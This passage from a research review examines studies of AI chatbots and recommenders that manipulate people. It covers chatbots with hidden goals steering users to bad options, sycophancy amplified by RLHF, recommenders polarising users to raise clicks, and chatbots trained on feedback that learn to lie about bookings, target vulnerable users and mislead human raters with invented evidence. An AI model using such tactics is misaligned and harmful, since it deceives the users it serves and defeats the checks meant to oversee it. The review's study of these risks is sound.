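Participants also couldn't opt out, since every trial required them to click one of the two squares. The trust game came closest to offering a way out, because an investor could send nothing. The selfish algorithm therefore had to make generous early repayments to keep her investing. Keeping her would presumably have cost it more if she could have switched to another trustee halfway through.

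An even split is also a poor baseline, because real companies already have designs that marketers have adjusted by hand. In the two-square task, the trained algorithm's target share of 70 per cent was 20 points above an even split, but only about 6 points above that of a good fixed schedule and no higher than that of a good hand-written rule that responds to choices.

Other differences between the experiments and real platforms could make steering easier in practice. A shop doesn't have to give its rivals' products as many rewards as its own, and a platform can change prices, wording and timing together. It can also keep correcting its model of how users learn. Dezfouli and colleagues propose doing this in experiments by testing an algorithm on people, refitting the learner model to their choices and then retraining the algorithm. The researchers expect this process usually to converge on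 the desired behaviour, and a platform with millions of users could repeat it every day.

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues treat their 69.8 per cent as a lower bound on what RaCaS could do, because they chose many of its details arbitrarily and better ones probably exist. That is plausible for their task of 100 clicks on two squares at a cent apiece. But they also acknowledge that the effect may shrink in real settings, so 69.8 per cent cannot be treated as a lower bound for a shop or a news feed.

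## Experiments with AI advisers and chatbots

Conversation is a more flexible way to steer people than timing rewards to make one option look better than another, because a chatbot can give reasons, flatter, frighten, invent facts and adapt each message to the last reply. It is also harder to study, because someone who changes her mind after talking to a chatbot may have fallen for a trick, been persuaded by a good argument or believed a false claim that she couldn't check.

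### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments on public policy, personal finance and health with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The chatbot was Gemini 3 Pro, one of DeepMind's own models.

Participants began by giving an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, the topic might be whether the police should use live facial recognition in public. In the finance experiments, people divided an imaginary $1,000, or a local equivalent, between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they compared two invented supplements, one more effective and the other with fewer side effects. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three conditions:

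- Cards: people turned over cards with arguments that favoured one side.
- Covert goal: people chatted with Gemini for at least five turns. Its instructions were to win them over to one side without deceiving them or inventing misinformation.
- Manipulation: Gemini again had a covert goal, but its instructions were to pursue it with manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt.

Participants then gave their opinion again and made two decisions that seemed to have real consequences. These are the percentages who did what the cards or chatbot favoured:

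| Outcome | Cards | Covert goal | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: became more convinced | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: staked a bonus on their portfolio | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Finance: asked to see an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: became more convinced | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: signed a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
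| Policy: donated part of a bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: became more convinced | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: gave up bonus money for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |
| Health: asked to see an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |

The rows on switching cover people who started on the other side. The rows on becoming more convinced show how many of the people who started neutral or in favour moved at least halfway to the end of the scale.

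In finance and policy, both chatbots changed opinions more than the cards did. They also led more people to stake their bonus and sign the petition, but their effects on the other four decisions were not statistically significant. In health, the manipulative chatbot persuaded more people to switch than the cards did, while fewer people became more convinced with the chatbot that had only a covert goal than with the cards.

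Akbulut and colleagues report odds ratios, which make the effects look larger than percentages would. For example, the odds of becoming more convinced about a fund were 4.76 times as high with the manipulative chatbot as with the cards, but the percentage of people who became more convinced was a little less than three times as high.

The weak results in health may have been due to the cards and the chatbot used there rather than to people's resistance. The health cards were fictional reviews from focus groups and persuaded people unusually well, which left the chatbots less room to improve on them. Participants also found the health chatbot repetitive and rated its knowledge at about 3 out of 5, versus over 4 in the other domains. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that Gemini's safeguards on medical topics made its answers less engaging.

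Results also varied by country. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the British and Americans differed from each other in only 5 of 12. In policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to sign, pay or ask for advice, although fewer of them became more convinced. These comparisons pool all three conditions, including the cards, so the differences may mean that people in India act more readily in such experiments, not that a chatbot can manipulate them more easily.

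### More manipulation, similar results

The researchers used a language model to look for eight manipulative cues in the policy conversations. It found at least one cue in 30.3 per cent of the manipulative chatbot's messages and 8.8 per cent of the other's. If the cues were spread at random across messages, a conversation with five chatbot messages would include at least one about 84 per cent of the time with the manipulative chatbot and 37 per cent with the other. Yet the two chatbots did not differ significantly on any policy outcome. Across all three domains, the manipulative chatbot did significantly better on 3 of 12 outcomes.

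People who received appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change their beliefs, while those who read attacks on another group, or messages casting doubt on sources such as the media, were more likely to change theirs. These are correlations, and the chatbot may have turned to guilt when someone was already resisting. The counts of these tactics are also uncertain, because the model that counted them was about 95 per cent accurate on clear examples but only 57 per cent on a set of difficult ones.

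The outcome measure doesn't distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion. Most of the effect in policy probably came from something other than the eight cues, since the chatbot that used them much less often had almost as large an effect. It could have come from better arguments, the chance to ask questions or more time spent on the topic. Every chatbot had a covert goal, so the experiments can't separate these explanations.

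The experiments also can't show that anyone was worse off for changing their mind, because a risky fund suits some investors and neither supplement was clearly worse. King (2026), who announced the results for DeepMind in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, cautioned that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

### Chatbots that recommend a bad option

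Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, avoided two of these problems by comparing manipulative chatbots with a neutral one and by giving people choices with a best answer. Their 233 participants worked through three imaginary scenarios, either financial (such as buying a product) or emotional (such as handling a conflict). Each scenario had one good option and three bad ones. The bad financial options included products the buyer didn't need and products that didn't exist, and the bad emotional ones included self-blame.

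People rated a set of options, discussed them with a chatbot and rated them again. One chatbot was neutral and tried to help the user. A second had a hidden goal of promoting a bad option, and a third had a hidden goal plus a list of psychological tactics.

| | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: moved to a bad option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: moved to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
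| Emotional: moved to a bad option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: moved to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper gives inconsistent figures for the first row. Its abstract reports 35.8 per cent for the neutral chatbot and 62.3 per cent for the one with a hidden goal, which would reduce the difference from 33 percentage points to about 27, still a large effect.

Part of that difference comes from the neutral chatbot's good advice, which moved nearly a third of financial decisions to the best option. No group decided without a chatbot, so the experiment can't show how much worse off people were than if they had decided alone. The six groups were also small, with about 39 people in each, and each person's three decisions were probably related. Nobody could lose real money, so participants had little reason to check whether a product existed. However, Sabour and colleagues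 excluded people whose health might make them vulnerable to distress, some of whom might have been easier to manipulate.

As in DeepMind's policy experiments, adding manipulative tactics made little difference. The chatbot given these tactics relied mostly on being pleasant. It tried to make the user feel good in 30 per cent of its financial messages and 46 per cent of its emotional ones, and it fabricated information in fewer than 4 per cent of messages.

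The tactics may even have made people suspicious. In the financial scenarios, 29 per cent of the people who used the chatbot with tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked. The figure was 13 per cent for the chatbot with only a hidden goal and zero for the neutral one. Even so, most people in every group called their chatbot helpful.

People may have followed the advice because they thought its source was on their side, which is a simpler explanation than any particular bias. Trusting an adviser is sensible when the adviser is honest, but a company that controls the adviser's goal can exploit that trust without knowing any psychology.

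### Persuasive explanations for wrong answers

An adviser can also mislead people through the explanations it gives for its answers. Li and Yin fitted a model of how people respond to explanations and used it to alter them. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) used no such model in *When AI Persuades*. They had a language model write persuasive explanations for incorrect answers and varied the reasoning, evidence, tone and layout. They then compared people's trust in these answers with their trust in correct answers that had ordinary explanations.

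More than 200 participants trusted the two kinds of answer almost equally. The most effective misleading explanations resembled expert writing, with citations or statistics, a neutral tone and reasoning suited to the subject. People were more vulnerable on harder questions and in medicine and business, and less so in mathematics and law. Younger people, those with less formal education and those who already trusted AI were also more vulnerable.

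People trusted right and wrong answers equally, which shows that they couldn't tell them apart, but not that persuasive writing was the reason. Someone without medical training might trust a wrong answer to a hard medical question just as much if its explanation were plain. The comparisons between styles are better evidence that presentation matters, because trust fell sharply when the style didn't fit the subject. But the styles can be combined in 126 ways and the study had only a little over 200 people, so any ranking of particular combinations is probably unreliable.

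Trust depended mainly on the explanation a person was reading and carried over little from one question to the next, though it fell gradually as people repeatedly spotted bad explanations. In the trust game, by contrast, an early betrayal can cost a trustee a great deal. An investor sees what she gets back after every round, whereas someone reading an explanation may never learn that the answer was wrong.

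Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Manipulate*, tried to measure the effect of particular biases more directly. They gave 120 people twelve tasks in which a chatbot's response appealed to authority, created urgency, claimed that most people agreed, appealed to the common good or did none of these. They then scored each person on an index that combined compliance, trust and emotional reaction:

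| Type of response | Average score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Authority | 0.58 |
| Urgency | 0.53 |
| Majority agreement | 0.49 |
| Common good | 0.46 |
| Neutral | 0.22 |

This ranking deserves little weight. The paper doesn't report compliance rates separately, and an urgent message could raise the index by upsetting people who then ignored the advice. The participants were recruited from academic mailing lists and professional online communities. Their average age was under 29, all had used chatbots before, and a third had studied computer science.

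The paper's statistics are also inconsistent. The reported effect size (a partial eta squared of 0.41) is about twice what the test result implies (0.19), and the paper gives two different correlations, 0.71 and 0.90, between the strength of the manipulation and the index.

Asif and colleagues report that the effects of authority lasted for a week, with a persistence score of 0.61. But the neutral condition scored 0.32 on the same measure, even though it involved no manipulation whose effects could persist. The study is at most a reason to test appeals to authority again, with a simple count of how many people comply.

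### Biases or information

If manipulative cues add so little, chatbots may persuade people mainly by giving them information. In large experiments on political persuasion, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that the amount of factual information in a chatbot's messages mattered more than personalisation or the size of the model. Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) likewise found that chatbots persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

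A comparison with skilled people supports the same explanation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (preprint, June 2026) reports four experiments by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, covering 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters from world championships. AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their topics, did research in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses.

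The researchers then limited an AI system to human typing speeds and message lengths. After coaching, experts could match it, which suggests that the AI's advantage came from producing more information more quickly. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children. The canvassers had to work in text, so the result may not extend to doorstep conversations.

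A large amount of information can persuade people without informing them. Someone who receives twenty claims in a few minutes can't check them all, and may treat their number as a sign that the source knows the subject. This heuristic fails when the claims are false or one-sided. The misleading explanations that Fan and colleagues tested worked best when they contained statistics and citations. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) also cites research in which prompting and further training made chatbots more persuasive but sometimes less accurate.

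In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) had 505 people each rate 32 comments on news stories. Half the comments contained a logical fallacy. To isolate the effect of authorship cues, the researchers showed every group the same comments and varied only what they told people about the author. On a five-point scale, people rated the logic of the flawed comments at 3.35 when they believed a human had written them, 2.53 when they believed an AI had, and 2.40 when they had no information about the author. Ratings of the sound comments were similar across groups.

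That is a large effect for a label, and it suggests that people could accept worse arguments from a chatbot that passes as a person, as covert AI accounts on Reddit have done. But the participants judged whether a comment was logical, not whether they agreed with it, and they didn't talk to anyone.

A group of chatbots may also seem more convincing than one. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, put each of 127 people in a group chat with three agents that ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In one condition, all three argued against the participant throughout. In another, one agent disagreed at first and the others joined it later. On factual questions, people facing united opposition changed their opinions faster and further than people facing gradual opposition, a medium to large difference (0.68 to 1.06 on a measure similar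 to Cohen's d). Opinions on questions of value moved less.

Lee and Lee attribute this to social proof, the tendency to treat agreement as evidence that something is true. However, three opponents also produce more opposing arguments than one, so the content differed too. Some participants suspected that the agents were coordinating and became more attached to their original opinion. A fairer test would give everyone the same arguments and vary only how many agents appeared to make them.

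Information probably explains more of the persuasion in these experiments than emotional tricks do, but this is only partly reassuring. A chatbot could harm someone using only true statements if it mentioned every advantage of an expensive pension and none of its fees, and the person assumed they had heard both sides.

### Whether personal data helps

Researchers disagree about how much more persuasive personalisation makes a chatbot. Sandra Matz and colleagues (2024) found that messages generative AI had tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones, but Hackenburg and colleagues found only small effects. Akbulut and colleagues, who review both, suggest that the difference may come from how each team defined and carried out personalisation.

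The value of personal data could also depend on the form of contact. A single advertisement can't be adjusted in response to a reply, so a profile supplies information that would otherwise be missing. In a conversation, people reveal their concerns as they go, and a chatbot can respond to them without a profile. If this is right, personal data should help most with short, one-way messages. An experiment could test this by giving the same profiles to a chatbot and to a program that writes advertisements.

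The small effects in conversation fit the results of the Choice Engineering Competition, where responding to each person added only modestly to the effect of a fixed schedule. But a profile of someone's personality or politics doesn't describe their biases. A seller might gain more from knowing that a customer is unusually loss averse than from knowing that she is an extrovert, but neither side of the dispute has settled whether this is so.

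### Flattery

A chatbot can also influence people by agreeing with them, which researchers call sycophancy. It differs from the other kinds of influence because the user supplies the conclusion. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues studied its effects on personal conflicts by comparing people advised by a sycophantic AI model with people advised by one that was less ready to agree.

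The sycophantic model made people significantly less willing to try to repair the conflict. Its answers were also less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this narrower focus may explain the effect, but this analysis was exploratory. Researchers could test the explanation directly by adding the other person's perspective to a sycophantic answer and measuring whether people became more willing to make amends.

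People nevertheless rated the sycophantic model's answers more highly, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. Training a chatbot on users' ratings can therefore encourage flattery. Developers also won't learn of the problem from complaints or cancelled subscriptions, because the users it affects are satisfied.

It is harder to say whether those users are worse off, because the study measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised or lost a friend. Someone who was in the right may lose nothing by refusing to apologise. The other person in the conflict can also be harmed, as defendants could be when altered explanations misled the people judging them.

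### Warnings before and during a conversation

Software might flag manipulation that people can't easily recognise. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built a cartoon dog that sat beside a chat window and barked when a separate language model detected a manipulative message. They tested it with 150 American participants, who planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot based on GPT-4o.

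At ten fixed points, the chatbot tried to influence the participant with flattery, biased descriptions of products, claims to human experiences, unrequested topics or harmful suggestions. At one point it described a hotel as a "boutique gem" and gave a rival a single plain sentence, although the first hotel cost more and had lower ratings. The researchers counted how often people followed the chatbot after these messages:

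| Group (30 people each) | Followed the chatbot | Compared with no warning |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 71.7% | |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | p = 0.073 |
| Briefing and a writing exercise | 59.3% | p = 0.073 |
| Warning at the time, easy to dismiss | 53.7% | p = 0.004 |
| Warning at the time, written reply required | 63.0% | p = 0.147 |

Only the warning that people could dismiss made a statistically significant difference. Judging by the spread of scores in each group, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 28 percentage points. The dismissible warning did 6 points better than the plain briefing, but the plausible range runs from 4 points in the briefing's favour to 17 in the warning's, so the experiment doesn't establish that warning people at the time works better than briefing them beforehand.

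Poonsiriwong and colleagues predicted that requiring a written reply would protect people most. This requirement appeared to protect them less than the dismissible warning did, though that difference was not significant either. Stopping to write may have distracted people from the decision.

The hotel choice gives the clearest evidence that a warning helped, because one option was worse on both price and ratings. Half of the people without a warning (15 people) chose it, compared with 13 per cent (4 people) of those who saw the dismissible warning. With so few people, the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The other choices are harder to judge, because people may reasonably accept a restaurant suggestion that comes with a compliment. There was also no neutral chatbot for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the 71.7 per cent was due to the manipulation.

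Poonsiriwong and colleagues' preregistered main outcome was whether people would flag manipulative messages themselves. None of the warnings significantly increased flagging, and 80 per cent of participants flagged none of the manipulative messages. The dismissible warning therefore changed choices without measurably improving detection. People may have seen no point in flagging a message that a warning had already identified.

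Other studies also suggest that noticing manipulation and resisting it are separate problems. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a shopping experiment in which fewer than a quarter of people noticed that a chatbot was steering them towards sponsored products, and "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce the effect. In another experiment they cite, people who correctly identified the steering often chose the promoted product anyway. Advance briefings have worked better against misinformation. A meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people found that they helped people tell reliable content from unreliable content. Most of that research used fixed material, such as posts, rather than conversations that mix useful advice with manipulation.

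False alarms may be the main obstacle to using such a tool every day. In the group with dismissible warnings, the tool missed about one of the ten planned manipulations but also flagged about four of the 18 other messages, which human checks suggest were nearly all harmless. In total, it flagged almost half of the chatbot's messages. People tend to stop noticing warnings they see often, and some of the warnings may have put participants off good advice.

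## Simulations of systems trained on engagement and human feedback

The chatbots in those experiments were instructed to manipulate people, and the algorithms were rewarded for steering them. Most companies don't set such goals. They train software to win clicks, viewing time or good ratings, and it is less clear whether that training can lead to exploitation when nobody asks for it.

### How a reward can favour a bias

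Training by reward makes a program more likely to repeat outputs that score well, but a score based on clicks doesn't record why people clicked. If alarming headlines get more clicks because people react quickly to threats, the program will show more of them, whether or not its designers know about this tendency. Lerman adds that these quick reactions are more frequent than considered ones, so they make up most of the data. What the program shows people then affects the behaviour that the next version learns from.

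Even a simple ranking can amplify a bias. In the MusicLab experiment, which Lerman describes, participants judged songs by unknown artists, ranked by number of earlier downloads. People pay more attention to the top of a list, so songs with a few early downloads attracted many more. A song's popularity varied widely between identical settings, and its quality was a poor predictor of how popular it became.

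Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes a chatbot agree more often with users' false beliefs. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers collect people's comparisons of answers, fit a reward model that imitates those judgements, and train the chatbot to score well on it. In an idealised version of the method,

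new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(s × reward)

where s is how hard the training pushes. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a false belief 20 per cent of the time, and agreeing scores one point more than correcting the user. Training raises the rate to 40 per cent if s is 1 and to 65 per cent if s is 2. A chatbot that never agreed with false beliefs would stay at zero, because training of this kind amplifies a tendency that is already there.

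Average scores can be a poor guide to which behaviour training will increase. Suppose that correcting the user always scores 1, while agreeing scores 0 nine times in ten and 5 the tenth time. Agreeing scores lower on average (0.5), and gentle training (s = 0.1) reduces the rate at which the system agrees from 20 to 19 per cent. Harder training (s = 1) raises that rate to 59 per cent because the rare high scores dominate.

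Shapira and colleagues found in computational experiments that reward gaps between agreeing and correcting were common and changed behaviour in every configuration they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop agreement from rising above its level before training.

### Longer sessions that are worth less

Engagement can mislead even a company that wants the best for its users. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that tries to make people happy but can see only how long they stay. In the model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side that conflict, much as in present bias, and the reflective side's preferences count as the user's own.

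A user views items one at a time. Each is worth v to her while she is still interested, and viewing it costs her W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each item, she stays interested with probability q. Each item also has a probability p of hooking her impulsive side, in which case she views the next one without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness". On average:

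- items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
- net value to her = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the items she wanted, and the second covers those she views after she has had enough. With v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, she wants ten items and gains 0.5 from each:

| Chance that an item hooks her (p) | Items viewed | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
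| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a visit would leave her 4 worse off. She foresees this and stops opening the app. Engagement on the platform climbs steadily and then collapses.

If the platform had instead found content that kept her reflective side interested for 14 items, her net value would have risen from 5 to 7. Sessions grow from 10 items to 14 in both cases, so session length can't show whether she is better off.

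Gripping content isn't always bad for her. Suppose the more gripping items are also better, so that v rises steadily from 1.5 to 2 as p goes from 0 to 1. She then does best when p is about 0.55, with sessions of about 11 items and a net value of 6.5. Sessions are longest, at nearly 20 items, when p is about 0.9, but their net value to her is zero.

This user knows before she opens the app how a typical visit will turn out. A user who underestimated how long she would stay, like the naive gym member who overestimated his visits, might keep opening it at p = 0.9 and lose 4 each time, so the model probably understates the harm to naive users. It also contains no data, so it can't establish how moreish any real feed is.

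### Recommenders that change what people like

The user in this model has fixed tastes. A program that earns reward over many visits might also gain by changing those tastes, which Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call user tampering. Training can produce tampering when recommendations change a person's opinions and the changed opinions bring more reward later. They say a program exploits this effect only if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned to make if they had no effect on opinions.

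They tested the idea with a Q-learner as the recommender, the same type of simple learning program that Dezfouli and colleagues used as a stand-in for people. It made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, choosing between left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources, and earned a point for every click. A "strong left" user began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10 per cent chance for each of the other two types. Whenever the program showed a left-wing or right-wing user an article from the opposing side, the user became more likely, on average, to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75 per cent.

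The program learned a three-phase strategy for left-wing users. It first tested what the user liked, then showed mostly right-wing articles, which got few clicks but hardened the user's views. For the second half, it showed left-wing articles, which the user now strongly preferred. It did the reverse for right-wing users, and it used similar strategies on users who were not in its training. The simulation's rules did not allow the centrist user's views to harden, and the program gave that user centrist articles.

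This strategy increases clicks only if opposing articles polarise the user quickly enough. If each one multiplies the strong left user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles by 1.1, showing her seven right-wing articles followed by 23 left-wing ones would get about 18 clicks on average, compared with 12 from showing her only left-wing articles. If the multiplier were 1.01, the same sequence would get fewer than 11 clicks, so polarising her would reduce the total. Kasirzadeh and Evans based the direction of the effect on research into social media, but they acknowledge that they greatly simplified it.

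Kasirzadeh and Evans also found that a crude policy earned similar rewards to the trained program. It recommended at random for ten rounds and then stuck with whichever source had done best. They find this worrying because training repeatedly arrived at the harmful strategy when a safer one was nearly as good. The result is also encouraging, since a platform in this position could give up the harmful strategy and lose little reward.

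*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated users who gradually adopted tastes that they expected the feed to satisfy. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably, which made them easier to engage, so a recommender could increase engagement by moving users towards those tastes.

Carroll and colleagues compared a short-sighted recommender, which maximised engagement with the next item, with one that maximised it over the whole interaction. They then judged the items people chose by two other standards: the tastes users had at the start, and the "natural" tastes they would have developed with a random feed. A third recommender earned reward for doing well on all three measures:

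| Recommender | Engagement | Value by original tastes | Value by natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with the added measures | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement, but the choices it led users to make had no value to them when judged by their original tastes. The added measures largely fixed this but reduced engagement by 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues describe that loss as slight, but few companies would willingly accept it.

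A real platform can't observe people's tastes, so Carroll and colleagues also fitted a neural network to the simulated users' choices and used it to predict how those users' tastes would change. The network ranked the recommenders correctly. However, the long-term recommender trained on the network's simulated users scored 3.36 on the three measures combined, whereas the network's estimate was 7.17. A company that relied on such a model could badly underestimate the harm.

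Natural tastes are also a debatable standard. A listener who discovers jazz through recommendations has moved away from both her original tastes and those a random feed would have given her, and may be glad of it. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless changes.

### Chatbots trained on thumbs up

Chatbots can adapt to a user far more flexibly than a program choosing between three news sources. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a chatbot to win approval from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta that had already undergone safety training. Other language models played the users and gave a thumbs up or down after one or two exchanges. The researchers trained the chatbot on this feedback, collected new conversations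 with the updated version, and repeated the process.

| Setting | What won approval | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Supporting a harmful wish | To encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| Booking | Not admitting that a booking had failed | To claim success or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky step | The user taking it and enjoying the result | To leave out the dangers |
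| Politics | Agreeing with the user | To endorse even extreme views |

The chatbot began with almost no harmful behaviour except in the advice setting, and learned these habits within a few rounds.

Not every therapy user would reward encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues also mixed two kinds of user. Vulnerable users had background descriptions implying that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The others came across as independent and preferred sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while advising everyone else properly. It could still tell the groups apart when the descriptions didn't say that anyone was gullible.

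A chatbot can gain approval by giving harmful advice only to vulnerable users. If 2 per cent of users are vulnerable and approve only of harmful advice, and the rest approve only of good advice, a chatbot that always advises well gets 98 per cent approval, and one that adapts to each group gets 100 per cent. This targeting is also hard to detect. A tester who read 100 random conversations would have about a 13 per cent chance of seeing no vulnerable user.

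Williams and colleagues tried several remedies:

- **Adding safety examples.** These reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, even when they made up 75 per cent of the training data. They did improve the chatbot's scores on standard tests, so it looked safer than it was.
- **Filtering the training data.** Another language model removed conversations that it judged harmful. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and learned to talk people out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.
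- **Testing for flattery and toxic language.** Standard tests often showed no change after the harmful training. When only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, they showed none at all.

Reading the chatbot's reasoning was not a reliable check either. When the researchers had it reason in writing before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

The results were similar with Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. These results still depend on simulated users who approve of bad advice immediately and never return to report what happened. Williams and colleagues argue that some real people, though probably a small minority, behave like this. That is plausible, but a real chatbot would usually have to work out who is vulnerable from the conversation, without a written description of the person's character.

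### Wrong answers that convince real raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which real people judged the answers. The researchers trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write computer programs, using rewards that imitated human judgement. The programming reward depended on whether the code passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with about two simple tests of their own.

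Wen and colleagues then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge answers from before and after training, with bonuses for being right. The models' accuracy barely improved, but people approved their answers more often:

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings from the same task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
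| Reading, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the reading model supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the tests people thought of. Nobody had asked the models to do either. When Wen and colleagues trained models to be correct instead, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

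The reading task made people easy to mislead. They had three minutes to check an answer against a passage that takes about 15 minutes to read, and even before the model was trained they were wrong more than 40 per cent of the time on questions with two options. The programming result is harder to dismiss, because those participants had ten minutes and could run the code. They spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and still made more mistakes. But there were only ten participants, and the increase in their error rate was barely significant (p = 0.049).

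### Where flattery enters training

Researchers often blame sycophancy on training with human ratings. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) checked this by testing three small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, after each stage of training. Developers typically train a model first to predict text, then on example answers, and then on people's preferences between answers.

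Yang and colleagues used three tests to measure whether a model gave up correct answers under pressure, echoed users' opinions and flattered people who asked for personal advice. Training on preferences increased sycophancy in four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. After fine-tuning on example answers, the models already showed at least 92 per cent of the sycophancy they had after preference training.

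The model OLMo 3 echoed users' opinions 79.6 per cent of the time after fine-tuning and 81.8 per cent after training on preferences. The figure then rose to 93.5 per cent, one of the largest increases, after a final stage that rewards answers a program can check, where flattery should not help.

These findings are compatible with Shapira and colleagues' formula, in which ratings amplify agreement only if they favour it. But they weaken the common assumption that ratings are the main source of flattery, at least in these models. Human approval could also enter earlier, if developers choose example answers that they expect people to like. The study is less relevant to companies that keep retraining a chatbot on its users' reactions, as Williams and colleagues simulated.

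### Whether deployed systems would do the same

These studies are good evidence that training can produce exploitation nobody intended. They can't show how often this happens in deployed products, because the researchers created conditions that rewarded it. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a set-up that rewards manipulation, and that not all real settings will do so. Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into their simulated users. Wen and colleagues didn't have to build a weakness into their raters, but they did choose the time limits.

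Companies also have reasons to avoid exploiting their users, most obviously that unhappy customers leave. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of users' comments, describes people who noticed flattery, stopped conversing with the chatbot and used it only for practical tasks. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, however, the risk of losing customers limits the harm but doesn't prevent it. The user keeps coming back as long as p is at most 5/6, and her sessions are longest when p is close to that limit.

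Rewarding a system for long-term results could reduce harm or increase it. A chatbot that lied about a flight booking would lose approval when the customer discovered the lie at the airport, so training on later feedback should discourage such lies. But in the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the recommender rewarded for long-term results did more harm than the one rewarded for short-term results, because its users' tastes changed along with the feed and they stayed engaged. Long-term rewards therefore discourage only the harm that people eventually notice and blame on the system.

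Filters have a similar weakness. The failures that Williams and colleagues found may overstate the danger, because deployed products presumably have several layers of filters that work better than a single small language model. But filters still work best against outputs that look harmful on their own, so they are less likely to catch a doubtful remark about the weather in New York.

Concern for its reputation may also lead a company to correct its chatbot. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that serve people's well-being, cites OpenAI's decision to withdraw updates that had made its chatbot too flattering. A company can evidently correct such a fault when many users notice the flattery, but a chatbot that misled only 2 per cent of them might never attract enough complaints to prompt a correction.

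## Field trials and records of deployed systems

The largest body of evidence from outside the laboratory concerns nudges, which governments and academics have tested on millions of people, usually to get them to save more, eat better or pay on time. These trials used letters, forms and cafeteria layouts rather than machine-learning systems, but they show roughly how much a change of wording or layout affects people going about their daily lives.

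### The average nudge

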